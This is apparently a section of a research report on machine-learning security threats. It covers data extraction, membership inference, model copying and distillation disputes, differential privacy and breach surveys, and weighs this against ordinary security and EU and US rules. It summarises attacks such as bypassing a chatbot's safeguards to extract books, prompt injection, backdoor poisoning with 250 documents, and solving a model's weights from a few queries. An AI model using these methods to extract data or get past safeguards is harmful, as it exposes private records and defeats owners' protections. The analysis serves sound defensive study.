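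An attacker doesn't always need to know what to look for. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted an older model, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers could check the addresses against that data, but an attacker would have to tell them apart from plausible ones the model made up.

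Commercial models have safeguards against repeating protected text, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1. Across eleven books under copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so these results are weak evidence about whether someone could recover a private letter that appears once.

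A model can also produce a sentence from its training data simply because the sentence is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to continue Wikipedia passages. It produced the exact next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages in its training data, but also for about 1.84% of passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

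Text that a model has memorised can still be very hard to extract. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could reliably extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 queries. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 texts as training data, but even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

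The lender's scoring model returns only a number, so it cannot repeat text. A chatbot that the lender trained on customers' letters would be a much greater risk.

### Membership tests on tables of data

In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked a tabular foundation model, which consults a set of labelled records for every prediction. They used five public datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applications. The table gives the average share of these labelled records that they identified at a 1% false-alarm rate.

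| What the attacker can do | Members found |
|---|---|
| See decisions only | 1.4% |
| See probabilities | 9.9% |
| See decisions and add records | 29.7% |
| See probabilities and add records | 75.4% |

Hiding the probabilities protects well against an outsider who can only query the model, but much less against a data supplier or insider who can also plant records.

Even the 9.9% detection rate would be of limited use for a broad search. Among the 10 million adults in the earlier example, the test would flag 19,800 borrowers and 98,000 others, so only about 17% of the people flagged would be borrowers. The largest dataset in the experiment had only 5,404 records, and a single record would probably affect the model's answers less in the lender's dataset of 200,000.

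### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction is very easy against the lender's formula if the website shows the predicted probability. When the refused applicant changes her years at the address from two to three, the prediction falls from 14.2% to 13.0%. That is a drop of 0.1 in log-odds, which is the weight on that feature. Four well-chosen applications give four equations, enough to solve for all four parameters.

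Sharma and colleagues point out that a thief may want a copy of a model to avoid paying for training or for each query. Wang and Luan add that a copy can help an attacker design altered inputs.

Nobody could solve for the billions of parameters in a large language model this way. A rival can use distillation instead, training its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

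Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them.

Also in February, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In an advisory on September 8, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Later that month, OpenAI accused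 Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The accused companies have given few direct answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the time it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI industry.

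Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use on their own models. The disagreement is over distilling another company's model without permission, and Fortune (2026) presented it as a question of where industry standard practice begins. "Theft" seems a loose description, since Anthropic still has its model and sells answers to anyone it accepts as a customer. If Anthropic's claims are right, the clearer wrongs are opening accounts fraudulently and breaking the terms of service.

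The complaint also seems inconsistent with AI companies' own use of other people's work. Ahmed and colleagues note that these companies argue that training on copyrighted books is fair use. One difference is that Claude's users accept a contract, while people who buy books usually don't.

It is unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges can't show that. EconoTimes makes a similar point about the wider Chinese industry. The best test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could easily do.

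### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. A training method M has this property if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. The method must include some randomness, usually added noise.

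To see what this means for membership inference, let S be all the results that would make an attacker say "this person was in the data". The formula then becomes

true detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can find at most 2.7% of members. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance that a neighbour had borrowed could raise that estimate to at most 5.3% by studying the model. A budget of ε = 10 guarantees almost nothing, because e^ε is then about 22,000 and the same 2% estimate could rise to 99.8%.

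The allowance δ also has to suit the size of the dataset. A method that published each record with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the formula with δ = 0.00001, yet it would on average expose two of the lender's 200,000 borrowers.

Noise barely distorts a pattern that many people share. To publish the number of defaults in a group with ε = 1, the lender can add noise that changes the count by one on average. That hardly matters for 1,200 defaults among 20,000 borrowers, but it makes the count useless for a group of two. Training a whole model is harder because the method has to protect many such patterns at once.

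Wahdany and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost to privacy protection on their five datasets. Their method splits the private records among several models, which vote on the labels of made-up records, and adds noise to the votes. The final model is trained only on the made-up records. Without privacy protection, accuracy averaged 76.7%, with both outcomes weighted equally so that guessing scores 50%. It fell to 71.2% with ε = 10 and to 55.6% with ε = 1, where the model lost about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. A lender with 200,000 records would probably lose less accuracy.

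On the German loan data, the membership test did little better than guessing under either privacy budget. Even the larger budget, with its weak guarantee, therefore stopped this attack in practice, but a better attack might still succeed. Differential privacy protects only the training records, so a rival could copy a model trained with it as easily as one trained without it.

### Query limits and coarser answers

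The lender can slow copying by showing only "approved" or "refused". An attacker would then have to search for the debt ratio at which the decision changes. Ten applications, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. By repeating this for other incomes and years at the address, the attacker can work out the approval rule in a few dozen applications. If the lender limits each person to three applications a month, this takes one person about a year, though a group could do it much faster.

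Query limits do less to stop membership inference, because the attacker trains the comparison models on their own computers and may need only one answer from the real model about each person. A limit reduces how many people the attacker can test, but it hardly protects a single target. Checking applicants' identities would help more, because the former spouse would then have to impersonate the borrower.

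Limits on queries per account also have little effect on large-scale distillation. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint averaged about 700 exchanges each, and new accounts replaced banned ones. Anthropic therefore looks for similar prompts across many accounts. This method can still miss a rival who buys records of real users' conversations, a practice that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as hard to stop.

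An owner can also try to recognise a copy afterwards. Sharma and colleagues describe watermarking, which builds a hidden mark of ownership into a model, and fingerprinting, which relies on quirks the model already has. These methods could support a legal claim but do not prevent copying.

### When querying pays better than stealing the database

A fraudster who wants the lender's records would do far better to steal a password to its database, which holds 200,000 complete and correct records, than to query the model. To find the same borrowers through membership inference, the fraudster would first need the incomes, debts and addresses of millions of people, and with that information would have little need for the database.

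Querying makes more sense when the model is worth more than its records and the owner already sells access to it. If each exchange cost two cents, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading language model. Stealing the parameters would give an exact copy, but the thief would have to break into the developer's servers, and the crime would be much harder to defend as normal business.

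Querying can also suit someone who wants a single fact from the data. For example, a former spouse may care about only one loan, and an author may want to show that a company trained a model on a particular book.

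## Surveys and a comparison with other critical systems

The main sources on how often attacks on machine learning happen are surveys of the people who build these systems and counts of published cases. Court cases, forensic reports and experiments are poor evidence of frequency.

### What practitioners have seen

Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that the organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the first sizeable survey of actual incidents, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes.

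Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify. The count of five may be too high, because two of those cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were caused deliberately.

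One of the remaining three cases was a kind of poisoning that few researchers study. Employees who labeled training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work without needing any knowledge of machine learning.

If the 139 people were a random sample, five cases would suggest a true rate between 1.5% and 8%. But Grosse and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and online machine-learning groups, and nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. People who had an attack to report were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the reported rate, while unnoticed attacks would lower it.

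Respondents were also asked for the most pressing security problem before the survey mentioned any particular attack. Their answers included 35 mentions of ordinary security, such as access control, and 21 of attacks on machine learning.

### Who can reach the data and the model

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. About a third let outsiders query the model and see its answers, and a quarter gave them no access. Only 6.6% said outsiders could access the training data.

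The survey compared these answers with the access researchers assume in their papers. The table compares the number of queries an outsider can send with the number that 40 published model extraction attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 16 |
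| More than 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
| No limit | 16% | |

The remaining practitioners didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker", since most attacks need a number of queries that few companies allow. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against a company with no limit. About 24% of these systems would therefore be open to it.

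Of the 16 poisoning papers compared, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which has been criticized as unrealistically high. Newer experiments have weakened this criticism, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed also adapted models that somebody else had trained, so an attacker could poison one of those models without touching the company's own data.

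The survey covers only the access that companies knowingly give. Someone with a data scientist's password could do far more than these figures suggest. Most of the companies were in Europe or North America, and fewer than 5% were in finance or insurance.

### Breach reports from IBM and Verizon

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports a yearly study of 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The title refers to criminals who used AI, mostly to impersonate people or create malware. Their victims may not use machine learning.

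Among the organisations surveyed, 21% reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

People easily confuse the two kinds of attack. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million overall and $6 million when the attacker used AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives the $6 million figure as the average for all breaches.

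The study also left out companies without a breach, so the 21% is not a share of all companies. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, about 2% of all companies would suffer such an attack. Baker Donelson describes the attack broadly, as any compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure, so a thief who used a stolen password to copy the lender's loan table would probably count. Part of the rise from 13% may be because more companies have AI systems to attack.

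The most common causes were weaknesses in the software around the models. Compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs accounted for 27% of cases, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%.

According to Security Management, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, while 40% of all organisations in the study had them. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 32% of organisations without the controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them. The real difference is probably smaller, because a company that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't proper.

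The cost estimates for particular attacks are less reliable. Two of the most expensive were prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and model inversion, which extracts sensitive data from a model. They cost roughly $6 million on average, according to OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*. But 21% of 602 is only about 126 organisations, spread over several types of attack, so a few expensive cases could change an average a lot. IBM also sells security products.

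Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on far more cases, with more than 31,000 incidents from 145 countries in the 2025 data, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its main findings cover criminals' use of AI and employees who put company data into unapproved AI tools, but give no separate figure for attacks on machine-learning systems. Some of the material on criminals came from Anthropic, where Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts to see how attackers use AI.

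Verizon's figures are still useful for comparing entry routes. It found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, more than began with stolen credentials, and that 48% involved a third party such as a supplier. IBM's study found that phishing was the most common way in, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The two studies use different samples and categories, so the lender shouldn't choose its defences based on either ranking alone.

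### Counts of published cases

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compiles 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Many happened because organisations had not followed standard security and privacy practice.

Larger counts exist, but they include attacks that had no real victim. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counted 89 attack scenarios, 60 of them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) counted 93 threats, 12 of them from that database and 55 from research papers. The database is unlikely to have lost 48 attacks between the two studies, so the fall from 60 to 12 probably reflects a change in what the researchers,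 from the same group in Montreal, counted.

The other 26 threats in the newer count came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by MITRE, an American nonprofit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. It notes that academics had staged some of the attacks without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry them out in real life.

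### Do real attackers use research methods?

Many of the best-known evasion attacks rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. For the lender's formula, the gradient is the list of weights, so an attacker who knew them could see that an extra year at an address lowers the score by 0.1. For a neural network, a computer has to calculate the gradient from the parameters, and the attack uses it to adjust the input step by step until it finds a small change that fools the model.

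Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals rarely use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved them. They then got data from a security company whose model detects phishing sites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

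This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones. A phisher who used gradients well would have made the model confident that the page was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it.

An attack that fools one model in a laboratory might fail against a system like Facebook's spam detection, which had several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers blocked attackers who sent many messages to test the system. Its response was delayed and depended on several layers, so a spammer couldn't easily tell which change had helped.

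Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winning team was the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks on machine learning at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

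The more recent *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same side. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, since outsiders can't see the model or query it, and that most defences against these attacks require too many resources for what they achieve.

However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker may be able to achieve a similar result without gradients. The attacker could change a file at random, keep whichever version does best against the detector, and repeat. If this works, a company that ignored research on gradients would be overlooking a real weakness. But random search requires many queries to the detector, so limiting them would make the attack harder.

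*A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) lists attacks on real systems, including bypassed malware detectors, copied models and poisoned search engines. These cases show that criminals attack machine learning, which Apruzzese and colleagues never denied. Their claim is about the methods attackers use, and they admit that "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The argument that attackers will prefer easier methods seems right for the lender, whose applicants can exaggerate their income. But it depends on how hard it is to get the expertise for a more technical attack, and AI agents may be making that easier. An amateur who couldn't adapt a research attack in 2022 might now get an agent to do it.

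### Change Healthcare as a yardstick

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that in February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They copied data and, nine days after getting in, encrypted the company's systems. Witty said the attack had locked the backups too.

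UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, and a second criminal group then demanded money for the same data. The company later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people and that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% an effect on patient care.

The ransom was less than 1% of what the attack cost the company. Most of the damage came from rebuilding and from the stoppage, because thousands of businesses could not get paid without Change. By comparison, the highest published estimate of the cost of rebuilding one model after an attack with ransomware such as ENCFORGE is $500,000.

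A machine-learning system could cause losses on that scale only if many organisations depended on it. A five-day stoppage costs the invented lender about $164,000. If 300 such lenders used one company's scoring model and none had a fallback, the same stoppage would cost them about $49 million together.

### Comparison with payments, hospitals and industrial control

The table compares a machine-learning system like the lender's with three other kinds of critical system. Industrial control systems are the computers that run power stations, pipelines and factories. The entries are general judgments, and individual systems vary.

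| | Machine learning | Payment systems | Hospital records | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Records, forecasts, a loan or a ransom | Money, directly | Personal data or a ransom | A ransom, or physical damage for a hostile state |
| How entry is made | Stolen keys, suppliers and insiders, but also application forms and training data | Stolen credentials, insiders and deceived customers | Stolen credentials, old software and suppliers | Remote-access accounts, suppliers and office networks |
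| How fast tampering shows | Often months, sometimes never | Usually hours or days | From minutes to years | Seconds, or months if readings are faked |
| Whether the flaw can be patched | Software flaws yes, learned weaknesses only partly | Usually | Usually, but old medical devices are difficult | Often only at a planned shutdown |
| Whether a clean state can be restored | Yes, with clean data and an old model | The accounts yes, the money often not | Yes from backup, but leaked data stays leaked | Software yes, broken machines no |
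| What stoppage costs | Little with a fallback, more if many firms share the model | Very high within hours | Delayed treatment and lost income | Lost output and possible danger |

Payment systems have the best protection against unnoticed tampering because the accounts have to balance. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Other banks stopped most of the orders, and the central bank discovered the theft within days, although $81 million had already reached the Philippines. A model's loan decisions can't be checked this way. The lender has to wait to see whether the borrower repays, and even a sound decision sometimes ends in default.

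Hospital records fall in between. If someone deletes a ward's medication list, nurses notice at the next round, but a changed allergy entry in one old record may stay hidden until the patient needs the drug. Records are easier to check than models, though, because a doctor can often repeat a test or ask the patient. Hospitals can also use paper for a while, much as the lender can go back to last month's model.

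Industrial control comes closest to machine learning in how hard tampering can be to detect. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The operators seem to have blamed ordinary faults when the machines broke. Control systems can also be very hard to patch. Modbus, a widely used communication protocol for industrial devices, originally had no way to check who was sending a command, and replacing every device that relies on it takes decades.

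The harm from a stoppage depends on whether people can do without the system for a few days. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office computers in 2021, the company shut its fuel pipeline for about five days, and petrol stations in the eastern United States ran out of fuel. The lender could stop making loans for a week without causing a comparable shortage.

### The case that this is ordinary security

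The people who broke into Change Healthcare used a stolen credential, like the intruders at Fireworks. Even a security team with no knowledge of machine learning would recognize IBM's most common causes of AI breaches, which are bad cloud settings and compromised applications. If the lender required a second proof of identity at every login, it would block many thieves, whether they wanted the loan table or the payroll.

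Insiders threaten machine-learning systems in the same way they threaten other critical systems. Two Sigma kept its model parameters in a database that too many employees could edit, and a bank that kept its customers' interest rates in such a database would have the same problem. Either database would need restricted access and a second person to approve changes. Backups restore a model just as well as they restore any other file.

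A lender with a limited budget and two data scientists should probably secure its logins, test its backups and check payslips before it spends anything on adversarial training. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that companies could have reduced the risk in many published cases through measures outside the model. For example, a cap on the size of each loan limits the damage if someone fools the model.

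### The case that machine learning differs

A machine-learning model learns its rules from data, whereas programmers write the rules for most software. Anyone who can add training records can change how the model behaves without access to its code. Foundjem and colleagues therefore list training data, learned parameters and live inputs as the targets in a machine-learning system, while attacks on other systems usually target networks, operating systems and passwords.

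Data can act as code in ordinary software too. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a box on a website that asks for a name, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs it. No such separation is possible in training, because its purpose is to let the data shape the rule. Language models have a similar problem in use, since instructions and documents both reach them as text, which is why prompt injection is so hard to prevent.

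Owners also have to repair a learned weakness differently. A programmer can correct one faulty line without changing the rest of the program, but a model has no such line, and retraining it may change its decisions about everybody. In the loan experiments, retraining on altered applications protected some networks and ruined others. Zhang and colleagues argue that isolated security measures and patches after release can't adequately deal with these weaknesses, so a company has to plan for security from the start. They were presenting a framework for such planning, but the experiments support their argument.

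Even after a repair, the owner may not know whether to trust the model. IBM researchers quoted by OODA Loop say that such attacks "undermine how AI models reason and respond" and that recovery is therefore partly a matter of trust. The lender can change a stolen password and know that the old one no longer works, but after repairing a poisoned model it can't test every possible loan application.

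The fact that an attacker's wrong decisions can look like normal errors is a weaker reason to treat machine learning as special, because Stuxnet also made sabotage look like ordinary equipment failure. The difference is still large in practice, because a few dozen fraudulent defaults are hard to detect among a lender's ordinary ones.

The strongest counterargument is that an owner can often check a model's decisions from outside the model. A lender can compare labels with its accounts, income with payslips, and live decisions with those of an approved copy. Securing a simple lending model is therefore mostly an ordinary security problem. Such checks help much less with an assistant that acts on emails from strangers, because there is no record of what it should have done, so its differences from other critical systems matter a great deal.

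### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act treats attacks on machine learning as a separate problem within cybersecurity. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial because their survey showed that many systems aren't open to every attack. A company could also use the words to argue that it doesn't need to do much.

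The Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. A European version of the lender would therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for its loan model but not for a model that only detects stolen cards. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

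American guidance builds on ordinary cybersecurity. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a voluntary cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. The draft has separate parts for protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A company can thus keep its existing security plan and look up what AI changes at each step.

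Banks have had guidance on faulty models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to have each model tested by people who hadn't built it, and to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance was mainly about honest mistakes, but it also said that only approved people should be able to alter a model's code and that banks should log every change. If read as applying only to code, those rules would not have covered the parameters that Two Sigma left unprotected.

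Supervisors have since left more to banks' own judgment. In October 2025, the OCC told smaller banks that they needn't test every model every year and could match the effort to the risk. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, which tend to be more serious in complicated models, but less suitable for fraud, because an insider may prefer a simple model that nobody has reviewed for three years.
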